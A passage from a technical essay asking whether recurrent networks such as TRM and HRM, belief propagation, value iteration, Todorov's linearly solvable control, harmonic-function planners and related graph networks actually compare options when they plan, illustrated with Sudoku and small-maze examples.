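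Selecting by residual can also fail because a run can settle just as firmly on a wrong answer as on a right one. Huang and colleagues found that for an ordinary TRM, taking the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote. After training with random starts and noise, taking the most settled run did as well or better. The problem was more severe in Helbling and colleagues' network. After conventional training, its residual predicted correctness no better than chance, because the network often settled firmly on wrong grids. After they trained it on states from its own longer runs, the share of Sudokus it solved rose from 32.6% to 99.2%, and a small residual became a strong sign of a right answer.

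Glass and colleagues' Probabilistic TRM adds noise to produce many runs, then chooses among them using TRM's halting estimate, which predicts whether an answer is correct. It reaches 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme. This method resembles planning in Bush and colleagues' sense more closely than choosing by residual does, because the system forms several candidates, predicts how each will turn out, and adopts the most promising.

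More starts do not always help, because every start within reach may lie in the same wrong basin. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows an example in which TRM settles on the same wrong answer with and without a disturbance to its state. The paper therefore proposes changing the input, either by adding a hypothesis about the solution or by restating the puzzle in an equivalent form. Changing the input changes the update rule, which can make the wrong attractor disappear. This may partly explain why Ren and Liu gained so much from relabelling digits.

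### What happens when a run reaches the solution

When a network's answer is wrong at the end of a run, the network may have settled on it or may need more time. Krishna and colleagues separated these cases by running trained TRMs for 512 segments instead of the usual 16, on 1,000 Sudokus from a player-compiled list of the hardest puzzles. A TRM with attention solved 59.2% of the puzzles at segment 16 and 87.5% at segment 512, while one without attention went from 74.4% to 91.9%. The TRM with attention later solved 283 of the 408 puzzles left unsolved at segment 16, typically around segment 62.

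The solution appears suddenly, along with a large change in the high-level state. For these late solvers, the state typically changed by 88% of its size in the solving segment, compared with 24% in the segment before. In 99.3% of them, this was the largest change up to that point. The state changed much less afterward. Of 875 solved puzzles, only 16 lost their solution at any point, and all 16 had recovered it by the end.

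On the puzzles that remained unsolved, the network's state was still moving vigorously after 512 segments. These puzzles were rated no harder than the others in the dataset. So failure in these TRMs usually meant wandering without settling within 512 segments, whereas Ren and Liu regard trapping at a false fixed point as the main limit on HRM. The two studies used different networks and puzzles, so both accounts could be right for their own cases. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) offers a possible link by connecting prolonged reasoning to basins with fractal structure, where almost identical starting states can lead to different outcomes.

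Mazes seem to need much less time than Sudokus. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that the hidden states change most at the first step on mazes and over several steps on Sudokus. This agrees with Ren and Liu's results, in which HRM found nearly all of its maze solutions in the first few segments.

A model can settle on a solution even when its update is not a contraction. Krishna and colleagues measured how much a small push to the state grows or shrinks in one segment. At solved states in the version with attention, a push in the direction the state was already moving typically shrank to about 0.3 of its size or less. A push in the most sensitive direction could grow about 27-fold, but after 16 segments it had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. In the version without attention, such a push was still nearly twice its original size after 16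 segments.

While a puzzle was unsolved, a perturbation one ten-thousandth the size of the state eventually grew as large as the state itself, even when its direction was random. If changing the activations mid-run changes the outcome, that is therefore only weak evidence that those activations carried a plan. Intervention tests need controls like Bush and colleagues' random vectors.

Movement near a solution can also look like hesitation between answers. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that HRM's state spirals towards its resting state, while the state of another recursive model, FPRM, flips from side to side. A component that shrinks by 1% per iteration needs about 690 iterations to fall to a thousandth of its size, however quickly everything else settles. When Park and Rusch removed the flipping component once, near the solution, FPRM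 settled sooner and gave the same answer, so the model was not switching between two answers at that stage. But suppressing the flipping throughout the earlier part of the run made FPRM less accurate, so it does contribute to the computation before the answer is stable.

Some designers directly train their models to settle cleanly. Es'kin and Smorkalov penalise states that are not in a stable equilibrium and report 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's 27-million-parameter Attractor Model reached 91.4%. Evidently, a model can solve these puzzles without getting stuck between rival attractors along the way.

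### Is competition between attractors a comparison?

A defender of the tests for planning could argue that competing attractors are options, which a network compares when its state settles into one rather than the other. Whether this is true depends on what determines which one it settles into.

Suppose that in the rule with attractors at 1 and -1, the answer 1 has a score of 0.8 and the answer -1 a score of 0.3. Swapping the scores changes nothing, because the rule uses only the sign of the starting state. Now let u be the score of 1 and v the score of -1, and change the rule so that the state moves towards 1 when z(t) is greater than v - u, and towards -1 otherwise. From a start at 0, the new rule reaches 1 with the original scores and -1 with the swapped scores, so it does compare the options. The comparison is imperfect, because a start at -0.7 leads to -1 either way. Both rules have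 the same two attractors, so finding such attractors in a network does not show whether it compares the options.

Ren and Liu's experiments suggest that HRM is closer to the first version. In their example, the correct resting state had no conflicts and the wrong one had some, yet the network's state went to whichever was nearer. Relabelling the digits gives broader evidence. Swapping the 3s and 7s doesn't change the merit of any candidate grid, so a network that chose between grids on merit should succeed or fail on the same puzzles as before. HRM's results changed enough that voting over relabelled copies gained 18.2 points. HRM may still evaluate candidates, but in an unreliable way that depends on the labels.

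A state that settles into the closer of two attractors has not compared their distances, because the update never calculates them. An observer calculates them after finding both attractors. If nearness alone counted as evaluation, a coin that wobbles on its edge and falls would be comparing heads with tails.

The runs that linger near a wrong grid and then leave it are a harder case. The network might be forming a candidate, detecting conflicts in it and moving on. The TRMs that keep moving until they solve the puzzle are consistent with this. Such a process would evaluate its answers, as Bush and colleagues require of a planner, but it would check one candidate at a time against a fixed standard and adopt the first that passes.

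In every run, the network does make a smaller comparison: its final layer scores the nine digits for each blank cell and picks the highest. It chooses each cell's digit separately, so it does not compare complete grids. For one TRM, Krishna and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring digits for each cell and used an ordinary backtracking program to search for a legal combination, which raised the share of solved puzzles by 22.3 percentage points. Some of this gain is due to the program, which could solve any Sudoku by itself if allowed to try all nine digits. But the result shows that the digits of a solution were often all among the top four, even when picking the highest-scoring digit in each cell failed to solve the puzzle.

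A large basin around the right answer can reflect evaluation done during training. Training penalises wrong grids, and over many updates this reshapes the basins so that the trained network reaches good answers without evaluating anything as it runs.

A maze with two routes would distinguish these possibilities better than Sudoku, where each puzzle has only one valid solution. The network would need to return one route per run, and each route on some runs. An experimenter could run the network from many starting states, lengthen the shorter route until it became the longer one, and repeat the runs from the same states. The basins would depend on the relative merit of the options if most runs then switched routes, but not if each starting state still led to the same route.

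## Message passing and the spread of values through a graph

HRM and TRM learned their update rules in training, and these rules can't simply be read, so it is hard to say whether either model compares options. Other systems work on a graph in which every node repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours, and some of their update rules can be written in one line. Some of these rules take a maximum or minimum over the alternatives and others take an average, so one can see where a comparison enters and what happens when it is removed.

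### Sum-product belief propagation

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, calculates probabilities for many linked variables at once. Each node i stands for a variable with a few possible values. A function φ(i) gives each value a weight based on local evidence, and a function ψ(i,j) gives a weight to each pair of values that two linked nodes can take. The probability of a complete assignment of values is proportional to the product of the weights for the values and pairs it contains.

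The aim is to find how probable each value of each variable is. Adding up all the complete assignments would take too long, since 50 variables with two values each have about 10¹⁵ of them. Instead, each node sends its neighbours messages. If r is a value of node i and s is a value of node j, the message from i to j is

m(i→j)(s) = Σ over r of φ(i)(r) · ψ(i,j)(r, s) · Π m(k→i)(r)

where the product runs over all neighbours k of i except j. To find the probability of r at node i, the algorithm multiplies φ(i)(r) by all the messages coming into i, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

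On a tree, a graph without loops, cutting the link between i and j splits the graph in two. The message from i to j summarises all the evidence on i's side and leaves out what j sent to i, so j never receives its own evidence back. The messages from the outermost nodes are final after one round, those that depend only on them are final after two, and so on. Every message is final, and the probabilities are exact, after as many rounds as there are links in the longest path through the tree. The messages are then at a fixed point, because more rounds don't change them.

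The update adds up the weights of all the possibilities at node i, rather than picking one, and passes on the total as the message.

### Evidence that travels round a loop

On a graph with loops, a node's evidence can come back to it and be counted again. Suppose three variables form a triangle and must all have the same value, A or B. The only evidence is at the first node and favours A by 0.6 to 0.4, so the right probability of A is 0.6 at every node. If all messages start out neutral, the second node gives A a probability of 0.6 after one round, 0.69 after two and 0.84 after five. Extra computation makes the answer worse, moving the probability towards 1, because the same evidence keeps going round the triangle in both directions.

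The constraint in this example is unusually strict, and the algorithm often does much better. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013; first published in 1999) compared the algorithm's results with exact probabilities on four networks. The messages often converged, and when they did, the resulting probabilities were good approximations. On the QMR network, the probabilities oscillated and had no obvious relation to the right answers. Some simple ways of stopping the oscillation led to wrong results. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes the oscillation as a switch between two sets of beliefs. This resembles DT-Net's alternation between two states, except that DT-Net's answers were usually right.

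Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004) showed in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* that the algorithm's fixed points, where it can settle, are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, an approximation borrowed from physics. Small changes have no first-order effect at a stationary point, so reaching one doesn't guarantee that the answer is the best available.

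### Taking maxima instead of sums

Max-product belief propagation uses the same formula but replaces the sum over r with a maximum. It is used to find the most probable complete assignment rather than the probability of each value.

Sum-product and max-product message passing can favour different choices even on a tree with two nodes. Suppose one variable is the first step, x or c, and the other is how the route continues. One route starts with x and has probability 0.4. Two routes start with c, and each has probability 0.3. The sum-product message gives 0.4 for x and 0.6 for c, and the max-product message gives 0.4 for x and 0.3 for c. Sum-product therefore favours c, the more probable first step, and max-product favours x, which begins the most probable route.

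Max-product compares the continuations inside its update. For c, both have a value of 0.3, so it keeps one and drops the other. If one continuation were slightly better, the other would have no effect on the result, whereas in sum-product both would contribute.

Taking negative logarithms turns products into sums and maxima into minima. This gives the min-sum algorithm, in which messages carry costs instead of probabilities. *Message-Passing Algorithms for Optimization and Inference* (Yedidia, 2011) describes it as also exact on trees. A route planner needs costs that add up along a path, and the standard planning algorithm has the same form as min-sum.

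### Value iteration in the eight-cell maze

Value iteration gives every state an estimate of the total reward to come and repeatedly improves it. For a state s and an action a, the update is

V(n+1)(s) = max over a of Q(n)(s, a)

Q(n)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(n)(s')

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching s' from s, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If each move has a certain outcome and a penalty of 1, and there is no discount, the rule becomes "add 1 to the smallest estimate among the neighbours", which is the rule used by the distance solver in the first section.

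In the eight-cell maze with the link f-b open, the short route from a to b goes through x, and the long one goes through c, d and f. Both routes then end with the same move from b, so b can serve as the goal. All cells start with a value of 0, and b's value stays at 0.

| Round | S | a | x | c | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
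| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A fourth round changes nothing. With V(x) = 1 and V(c) = 3, the value at a is

V(a) = min(1 + 1, 1 + 3) = min(2, 4) = 2

The minimum at a is a local comparison between moving to x and moving to c. The 4 does not affect V(a), which would still be 2 if c were 100 moves from the goal.

*Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) notes that value iteration converges to the right values from any starting estimates. With discounting, this follows from Banach's theorem. If two sets of estimates differ by at most D in any state, then after one update the Q-values differ by at most γD, because the rewards cancel and the probabilities only average the differences. Taking the largest Q-value in each state can't increase this gap, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The update is therefore a contraction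 with λ = γ. Without discounting, this argument fails because the gap need not shrink. For instance, if every estimate except b's rose by 1, V(a) would also rise by 1 in the next round. The values in the small maze still settle because every cell can reach the goal.

Value iteration works on mazes with loops, unlike sum-product on the triangle, because its variables are the positions at successive moves, which form a chain however many loops the maze has. Each round passes one min-sum message backwards along that chain. This idea leads to treating planning as inference over whole trajectories.

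### Control problems without a minimum in the update

The link between max-product and value iteration suggests a planner based on sums. Emanuel Todorov found one. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, an agent does not pick from a list of actions. It starts with default probabilities p(i,j) of moving from state i to state j, and can replace them with any probabilities u(j) it likes, at a price. The cost of one step is

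q(i) + Σ u(j) log(u(j)/p(i,j))

The first part is the cost of being in state i. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent keeps the default probabilities and grows as it departs from them. The agent cannot make a move that has a default probability of zero.

Let v(i) be the lowest expected total cost from state i, and let z(i) = exp(-v(i)), which Todorov later calls the desirability of the state. The agent has to minimise

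q(i) + Σ u(j) [log(u(j)/p(i,j)) + v(j)]

With N = Σ p(i,k) z(k), this expression is equal to

q(i) - log N + Σ u(j) log(u(j) / (p(i,j) z(j)/N))

The last sum is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero when

u(j) = p(i,j) z(j) / N

These are the best probabilities. The remaining cost is v(i) = q(i) - log N, and in terms of z this becomes

z(i) = exp(-q(i)) Σ p(i,j) z(j)

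The equation no longer contains a minimum, because the minimisation has been done algebraically, once for every problem of this type. The program only has to take weighted averages. In matrix form, the equation is z = GPz, where P holds the default probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix of the factors exp(-q). Todorov proves that applying GP repeatedly, starting with every z at 1, converges to the unique solution.

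In the eight-cell maze, let the agent move only forwards, with x and c equally likely by default at a. Let g = exp(-q) be the factor by which each move reduces desirability. (This g plays the part of a discount, but it comes from the cost of each state. Todorov treats discounting over time separately, and there the equation is no longer linear.) With z(b) = 1,

z(x) = g and z(c) = g³

because c is three moves from b. The probability of choosing x at a is therefore

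g / (g + g³) = 1 / (1 + g²)

which is 0.8 when g = 1/2.

The averaging rule does well on the tests for planning, although its repeated update never picks the better of two moves. With every z starting at 1 and g at 1/2, the agent takes the shorter route with probability 0.5 after one round, 0.67 after two and 0.8 after three. The same rule works on a maze of any size, and the values of z form a readable plan. If an experimenter holds z(x) at 0, the agent always goes to c.

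Desirability can also be learned without taking a minimum over actions. Todorov's Z-learning estimates it from observed moves. After a move from i to j, it shifts z(i) a little towards exp(-q(i)) z(j), so each update involves only one next state. Q-learning, the standard method it resembles, takes a minimum over the actions available in the next state. In Todorov's tests on grid worlds, the two methods learned equally fast on a small problem, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

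### Is normalizing a comparison?

The repeated update contains no minimum, but the agent still has to turn z into a move, which it does by dividing p(i,j) z(j) by the total over all possible moves. This is the only step at which the scores of x and c affect the choice between them, so it matters whether the division counts as comparing options.

The earlier definition suggests that it does count. Each option has its own score, and when the defaults are equal, the odds depend only on the ratio between the scores. If an experimenter swaps z(x) and z(c) just before the readout, the probability of x falls from 0.8 to 0.2. As with MuZero's search, the evaluations determine the odds and not the move itself. Dead-end filling differs because it closes c in the loop-free maze whatever happens to x. Here, reducing z(c) to 0 raises the probability of x from 0.8 to 1, although x is no better than before.

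One objection is that division only changes the scale, because every score is divided by the same total and no step checks which is larger. The neuroscience paper *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency* defines a similar-looking quantity, the "relative desirability" of an option, and normalises the values to add up to 1. But the formula for relative desirability already contains the probability that an option has a lower cost than the alternatives, so the comparison comes before the normalising. By contrast, Todorov's z(x) contains no information about c when moves go only forwards.

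The agent could also produce the same odds without dividing. It could pick x or c at random, accept the pick with a probability equal to its desirability, and try again if it rejects the pick. With g = 1/2, it accepts a pick of x half the time and a pick of c one time in eight, so it ends up at x 80% of the time. It needs about three tries on average. On many runs it accepts x on the first try and never looks at c's score.

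On such a run, the agent checks one option against a random standard, which is not a comparison under the definition. Over many runs, however, its odds depend on the relation between the two scores exactly as they would if it divided. An experimenter who swapped the scores and counted the choices could not tell this method from dividing. The swap test therefore shows whether the scores matter relative to each other, but only individual runs can show whether the agent ever compares them.

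### From averaging to minimizing

As g approaches 0, the probability of taking x approaches 1, and the agent behaves like one that always takes the shorter route. The values change in the same way. Dividing v(a) by q, the cost of one move, gives a kind of distance from a to the goal:

v(a)/q = -(1/q) log(½ exp(-2q) + ½ exp(-4q))

The 2 and the 4 are the lengths of the two paths from a to b. The table shows what happens as the penalty for moving increases.

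| Cost per move, q | g | v(a)/q | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.68 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.57 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 2.14 | 0.99995 |

As the move cost q increases from near zero, v(a)/q falls from the average of 2 and 4 toward their minimum. The influence of the worse option fades gradually, so there is no value of q at which the system starts to compare the routes. A small increase in the cost-to-go at c raises the cost-to-go at a by a fraction of that increase. The fraction equals the probability of choosing c, which is 0.2 when g = 1/2, whereas in value iteration it is 0.

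Todorov used this limit to find shortest paths. On a small grid with q = 50, rounding the results down gave the exact path lengths. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) applied the same method to a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. With q = 40, the method recovered every path length after rounding and ran about five times as fast as his implementation of dynamic programming. Values of q that are too large cause numerical errors because the computer rounds exp(-q) down to zero.

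Away from the limit, the agent does not always favour the shortest route. Suppose that x had nine more exits, all leading to places that cannot reach the goal. The default chance of leaving x in the right direction would be one in ten, so with g = 1/2, z(x) would fall to 0.05, below the 0.125 at c. The agent would then choose the longer route 71% of the time, because it is penalised for steering away from the wrong exits. Todorov describes this as a preference for error tolerance. It results from summing over all possible next steps, which is also why sum-product ranked c higher when c had more ways to continue.

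Whether the update averages or minimises even depends on how one writes it. In terms of z, the rule takes a weighted average. In terms of v, the same rule is

v(a) = q - log(½ exp(-v(x)) + ½ exp(-v(c)))

which mathematicians call a soft minimum. The two versions go through the same states in the same order. Someone who decoded z from a network would describe the update as averaging, and someone who decoded v would describe it as a slightly blurred choice of the cheaper option.

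### Harmonic functions

Robot planning has an older example of planning by averaging. In many robot planners, the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it, but a robot that follows the combined forces can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the goal. Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, avoid this with harmonic functions, which satisfy Laplace's equation. On a grid, the equation requires the value of every free cell to equal the average of its neighbours' values. The planner holds obstacles at 1 and the goal at 0, and repeatedly replaces every other cell's value with its neighbours' average.

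The free space can't contain a local minimum, because a cell that equals the average of its neighbours can't be lower than all of them. A robot that always moves to the lowest neighbouring cell therefore reaches the goal. The same solution works from every starting point, as long as the goal and the obstacles don't move. The values settled after 639 iterations in one maze on a 55x44 grid, and after 303 in another example on a 30x41 grid.

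The eight-cell maze shows how the rule chooses a route. Each closed side of a cell counts as an obstacle with value 1, and b stays fixed at 0. With f-b open, x settles at about 0.73, a at 0.92 and c at 0.96, so a robot at a goes to x and then to b. Each value is the probability that a random walk from that cell hits a wall before it reaches b. The planner therefore avoids places where a random walk is likely to hit a wall, and may choose a long, wide route over a short, narrow one.

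This system also compares options at the readout. The robot moves to the neighbour with the lowest value, so swapping the values of x and c at that moment would send it to c. This readout is closer to value iteration's than to Todorov's because it picks a minimum, although the update that produced the values only averages.

Averaging can run out of numerical precision far from the goal. In a narrow corridor, the difference between a cell's value and 1 shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with each cell further from the goal. After about 30 cells, a 64-bit floating-point number cannot distinguish the value from 1, and the surface goes flat. Connolly and colleagues fixed this problem in their experiments by adding digits wherever flat regions remained, and their harder examples needed up to 80 bits per cell. Todorov's method has the same weakness when q is large. Value iteration does not, because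 it stores distances, and 49 and 50 are as easy to tell apart as 1 and 2.

### Value Iteration Networks

These algorithms require someone to supply the map and the costs. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a network that learns them. It turns the picture of a grid into a map of rewards, and then a convolution produces one channel for each action, containing the estimated value of taking that action in each cell. The network takes the largest value for each cell across the channels, feeds the results back into the convolution along with the rewards, and repeats this K times. A final layer uses the action values at the agent's position to give a probability for each move.

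The network therefore has weight tying, input injection and a maximum over actions at every iteration. Tamar and colleagues trained it to imitate shortest paths on grids with random obstacles, and tested it on new maps. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network and with a fully convolutional one, whose first layer covers the whole map. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

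| Grid | Value Iteration Network | Convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| 16x16 | 99.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 28x28 | 97.0 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

The advantage grows with grid size. However, Tamar and colleagues increased K in proportion to the grid, and their results show transfer to new layouts. This is a weaker test than running one network on far larger mazes, as Bansal and colleagues did. Weight tying also helped. On 16x16 grids, giving each iteration its own weights reduced success from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data.

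A built-in maximum alone doesn't show that the network compares options, because training determines what the channels mean. If the channels didn't correspond to actions, taking the maximum over them wouldn't compare routes, just as it doesn't in an image classifier. There is fairly good evidence that they do correspond to actions. The learned rewards are strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere, and the resulting values rise towards the goal around the obstacles.

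*Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that the network's transition weights are the same everywhere on the grid, so it cannot record that a particular move is impossible. It has to discourage the move by giving the obstacle a low reward. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) describes value iteration as a generalisation of Dijkstra's algorithm. It calls these networks impractical for long-horizon problems and uses a hierarchical version.

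### Recurrent Relational Networks on Sudoku

In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) trained a network to compute its own messages. Their network treats each of the 81 cells of a Sudoku as a node, with links to the other cells in the same row, column and box. At every step, a small learned network uses the states of each pair of linked cells to compute a message for that link. Each cell adds up its incoming messages and updates its state using the sum, its previous state and the original clue. A readout then gives a probability for each of the nine digits.

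Adding the messages resembles sum-product belief propagation, which multiplies probabilities, the same as adding their logarithms. Palm and colleagues trained the network with 32 steps of message passing and applied a loss at every step to encourage it to settle on the solution. The table gives the percentage of 17-clue puzzles, the hardest in their data, that were solved completely. The figures for belief propagation come from earlier work.

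| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Network trained with one step | 0 |
| Recurrent network, 32 steps | 94.1 |
| Recurrent network, 64 steps | 96.6 |
| Belief propagation, parallel updates | 53.2 |
| Belief propagation, random order | 61.7 |
| Belief propagation, modified for Sudoku | 92.5 |

The gain from 32 to 64 steps clearly shows that the network can benefit from more computation than it used in training. Easier puzzles, with 33 clues, still needed about ten steps. A version trained with a loss only at the last step performed worse and did not learn to converge. All the puzzles were 9x9, so these experiments did not test transfer to larger ones.

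In Palm and colleagues' example, the network first removes the digits 6 and 4 from the other cells in the row where they are given, and the remaining probabilities sharpen over the following steps. The early steps look more like dead-end filling than comparing one grid with another. But the readout does compare the digits within a cell, as TRM's does.

The formula sums the messages, but the learned functions that create them and update the cells could still contain a comparison. Palm and colleagues point out that each message depends on the receiving cell's state, so a cell can in effect select which messages get through. They also suggest that a cell could hold its current best guess in one part of its state while working on something else in another. Todorov's formula supports a claim of "no comparison in the update" because every term is specified, but a formula with learned parts can't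 support that claim.

### Graph networks that solve for an equilibrium

Many textbook algorithms end in a state that further steps would not change. For example, once a program has found the shortest distances in a graph, another round doesn't change them. Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, therefore trained graph networks to find the end state directly, as the solution of a fixed-point equation. They support this with the theory of programming languages, which defines the meaning of a "while" loop as the least fixed point of a function, however many comparisons the loop's body contains.

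Each of the ten algorithms had its own network, trained on problems with 8 to 16 elements and tested on problems with 64. The conventional network used the same message-passing component as the equilibrium network, but it trained with the right number of steps for each problem, which the equilibrium network never received. The table gives accuracy in percent, whose definition varies between algorithms.

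| Algorithm | Conventional | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford (shortest paths) | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest paths) | 52.5 | 55.8 |
| Shortest paths without cycles | 94.2 | 89.8 |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 93.6 | 88.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Depth-first search | 16.9 | 40.6 |
| Strongly connected components | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Binary search | 94.7 | 59.0 |
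| Minimum | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Insertion sort | 27.1 | 86.9 |
| Average | 71.4 | 75.4 |

The equilibrium network's higher average depends heavily on sorting. The two networks perform similarly on most of the other tasks, but the equilibrium network does much worse at binary search, where Georgiev and colleagues found that it severely overfit to the usual way of presenting the task. Training it to follow the conventional network's sequence of states raised its binary search score to 77.3%. The equilibrium network was also much faster on some tasks, taking 0.026 seconds per sorting problem compared with 0.568 for the conventional network.

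The Bellman-Ford result is the most direct evidence on whether a network compares routes, because the test graphs contain many routes of different lengths. Single-route mazes could not show whether DT-Net did this. The graphs have 64 nodes, and each possible link is present with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so a typical node has between about 6 and 57 neighbours. A network that ignored the routes' relative lengths would do badly on them. The high accuracy on these graphs, which are at least four times the training size, is therefore good evidence that the network compares lengths somewhere in its computation.

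It is less clear where the minimum would appear. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*, the first version of this work, stressed that an iteration of the network need not correspond to a step of the algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues used Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier states, so a researcher who looked for the minimum at the step where the textbook algorithm computes it might well miss it.

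The solver also selects which of its visited states to return. By default, it returns the one with the smallest residual, but Georgiev and colleagues changed it to return the first one whose relative residual falls below 0.1. Like other stopping rules, neither version selects between routes.

### The update, the readout and the whole function

The claim that a system "makes no comparison" can refer to the repeated update, the step that turns the final state into a move, or the way the system's choices depend on the options. The four procedures that work on the maze differ in which of these versions of the claim are true of them.

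| Procedure | Update | Readout | Effect of relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end filling | Checks each cell by itself | Returns every open cell | None |
| Value iteration | Takes a minimum | Takes the lowest cost | Picks the shortest route |
| Linearly solvable control | Takes a weighted average | Sets odds by desirability | Favours the shorter route, more strongly as g falls |
| Harmonic functions | Takes an average | Takes the lowest neighbour | Usually favours short routes, but also wide ones |

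A description of the update alone is a weak basis for the claim. Todorov's rule is an average when written with z and a soft minimum when written with v, and raising q gradually turns it into an ordinary minimum. The readout also matters, because the averages alone don't determine how the robot moves. If the robot reaches the goal by moving to the neighbour with the lowest value, a comparison of options has determined its route.

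Describing the whole function can rule out a comparison of route lengths more reliably than it can establish one. Dead-end filling keeps both routes however long they are, so no comparison of their lengths can be affecting its answer. But a system whose choices follow relative length doesn't have to compare anything when it runs. A table listing the best move for every cell of every maze would always choose the shorter route, because whoever filled it in had already made the comparisons.

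So the second premise of the counterexample, that the system does not compare options, holds for dead-end filling at all three levels. For linearly solvable control and harmonic planning, it holds at most for the update. These two methods show that a planner can do nearly all its computation by averaging and compare options only in a single step at the end. A study that examined only the recurrent part of a network would miss that comparison.

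## Iterative inference that refines one plan

Value iteration and the averaging methods store a number for every cell. Other systems hold one complete plan, or one estimate of the best action, and improve it a little at every iteration. These systems are promising counterexamples to the tests for planning, because they produce actions, ordinary training can create them, and nothing in their design compares one plan with another. But most follow a gradient, which arguably amounts to comparing a plan with its neighbours.

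### Guessing an answer and then improving it

The method comes from statistical inference. Suppose a model produces pictures of handwritten digits from a short list of hidden numbers. Given a picture x, the problem is to infer which hidden numbers probably produced it. The exact answer is a probability distribution that usually takes too long to compute, so people approximate it with a simpler one, such as a Gaussian. Let μ be the means and variances of that Gaussian. An objective L(x, μ) measures how good the approximation is. It rises when the hidden numbers reproduce the picture well, and falls when they are far from the values expected before seeing the picture.

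The traditional method improves μ by gradient ascent:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η ∇L

Here η is a step size, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast L changes as each number in μ changes. The procedure has to start again for every picture. Amortized inference replaces it with a network that guesses μ in one pass:

μ = f(x)

Training the network takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later picture, which is why the method is called amortized inference. The network's guess is usually somewhat worse than the best μ, and researchers call this difference the amortization gap.

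Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, combined the two methods. Their network receives the current estimate and its gradient, and outputs a better estimate:

μ(t+1) = f(∇L(t), μ(t))

In practice, the network also outputs a gate g between 0 and 1, and the new estimate is gμ(t) + (1 - g)f. With g fixed at 1/2 and f at 1, this is the halving rule.

In one of their models, the gradient for the mean is the image reconstruction error, converted into changes to the latent variables, minus the difference between the current estimate and the values expected under the prior. Both errors are computed from the current estimate, so the update doesn't need a second estimate.

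The table compares one-pass networks with iterative ones on pictures of digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news stories (RCV1). Lower is better throughout.

| Data and measure | One pass | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nats | 84.14 | 83.84 |
| CIFAR-10, bits per input value | 5.823 | 5.64 |
| RCV1, perplexity | 323 | 285 |

The gain is small on MNIST and much larger on RCV1. Marino and colleagues also trained MNIST models with 2, 5, 10 and 16 iterations, and results improved with more iterations. A model trained with 16 iterations reached better estimates than standard gradient methods and stayed stable for hundreds more iterations. So in this task, which involves no choice between actions, iterative inference benefits from extra computation up to a point and then settles.

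### Planning as inference

Inference normally explains something that has happened. Planning as inference treats the actions as the hidden quantities, assumes that the agent has reached its goal, and asks which actions would explain the success. In the version that Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, set out, the probability of "success" given a trajectory τ grows with its total reward R(τ):

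p(success | τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/α)

The temperature α controls how sharply the method favours high rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given success is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of success given that trajectory.

In the eight-cell maze with the link f-b open, the two routes from S to G take 4 and 6 moves. If each move costs 1, α is 1, and the routes are equally likely beforehand, then given success, the short route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the long one. Its probability is therefore 0.88, the same as for Todorov's agent when each move costs 1.

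Adding up every trajectory is impossible in most problems. The usual approximation adjusts a simpler distribution π to maximise

A = (expected reward under π) - α × (divergence of π from the default distribution)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that appears in Todorov's costs. In the small maze, π is just the probability u of taking the short route, and with α = 1 the slope of A is

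dA/du = 2 - log(u/(1 - u))

The 2 is the difference between the lengths of the two routes. At u = 0.5 the slope is 2, so gradient ascent raises u until it reaches 0.88. Swapping the lengths changes the 2 to -2, so gradient ascent lowers u instead. Here a gradient method does compare options, because its state assigns a probability to each route and the slope contains the difference between their scores.

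This approach doesn't work when there are too many trajectories to list. A robot's possible actions form a continuum, and π is usually a Gaussian, which has one peak. Its mean is in effect a single proposed action, which the gradient shifts.

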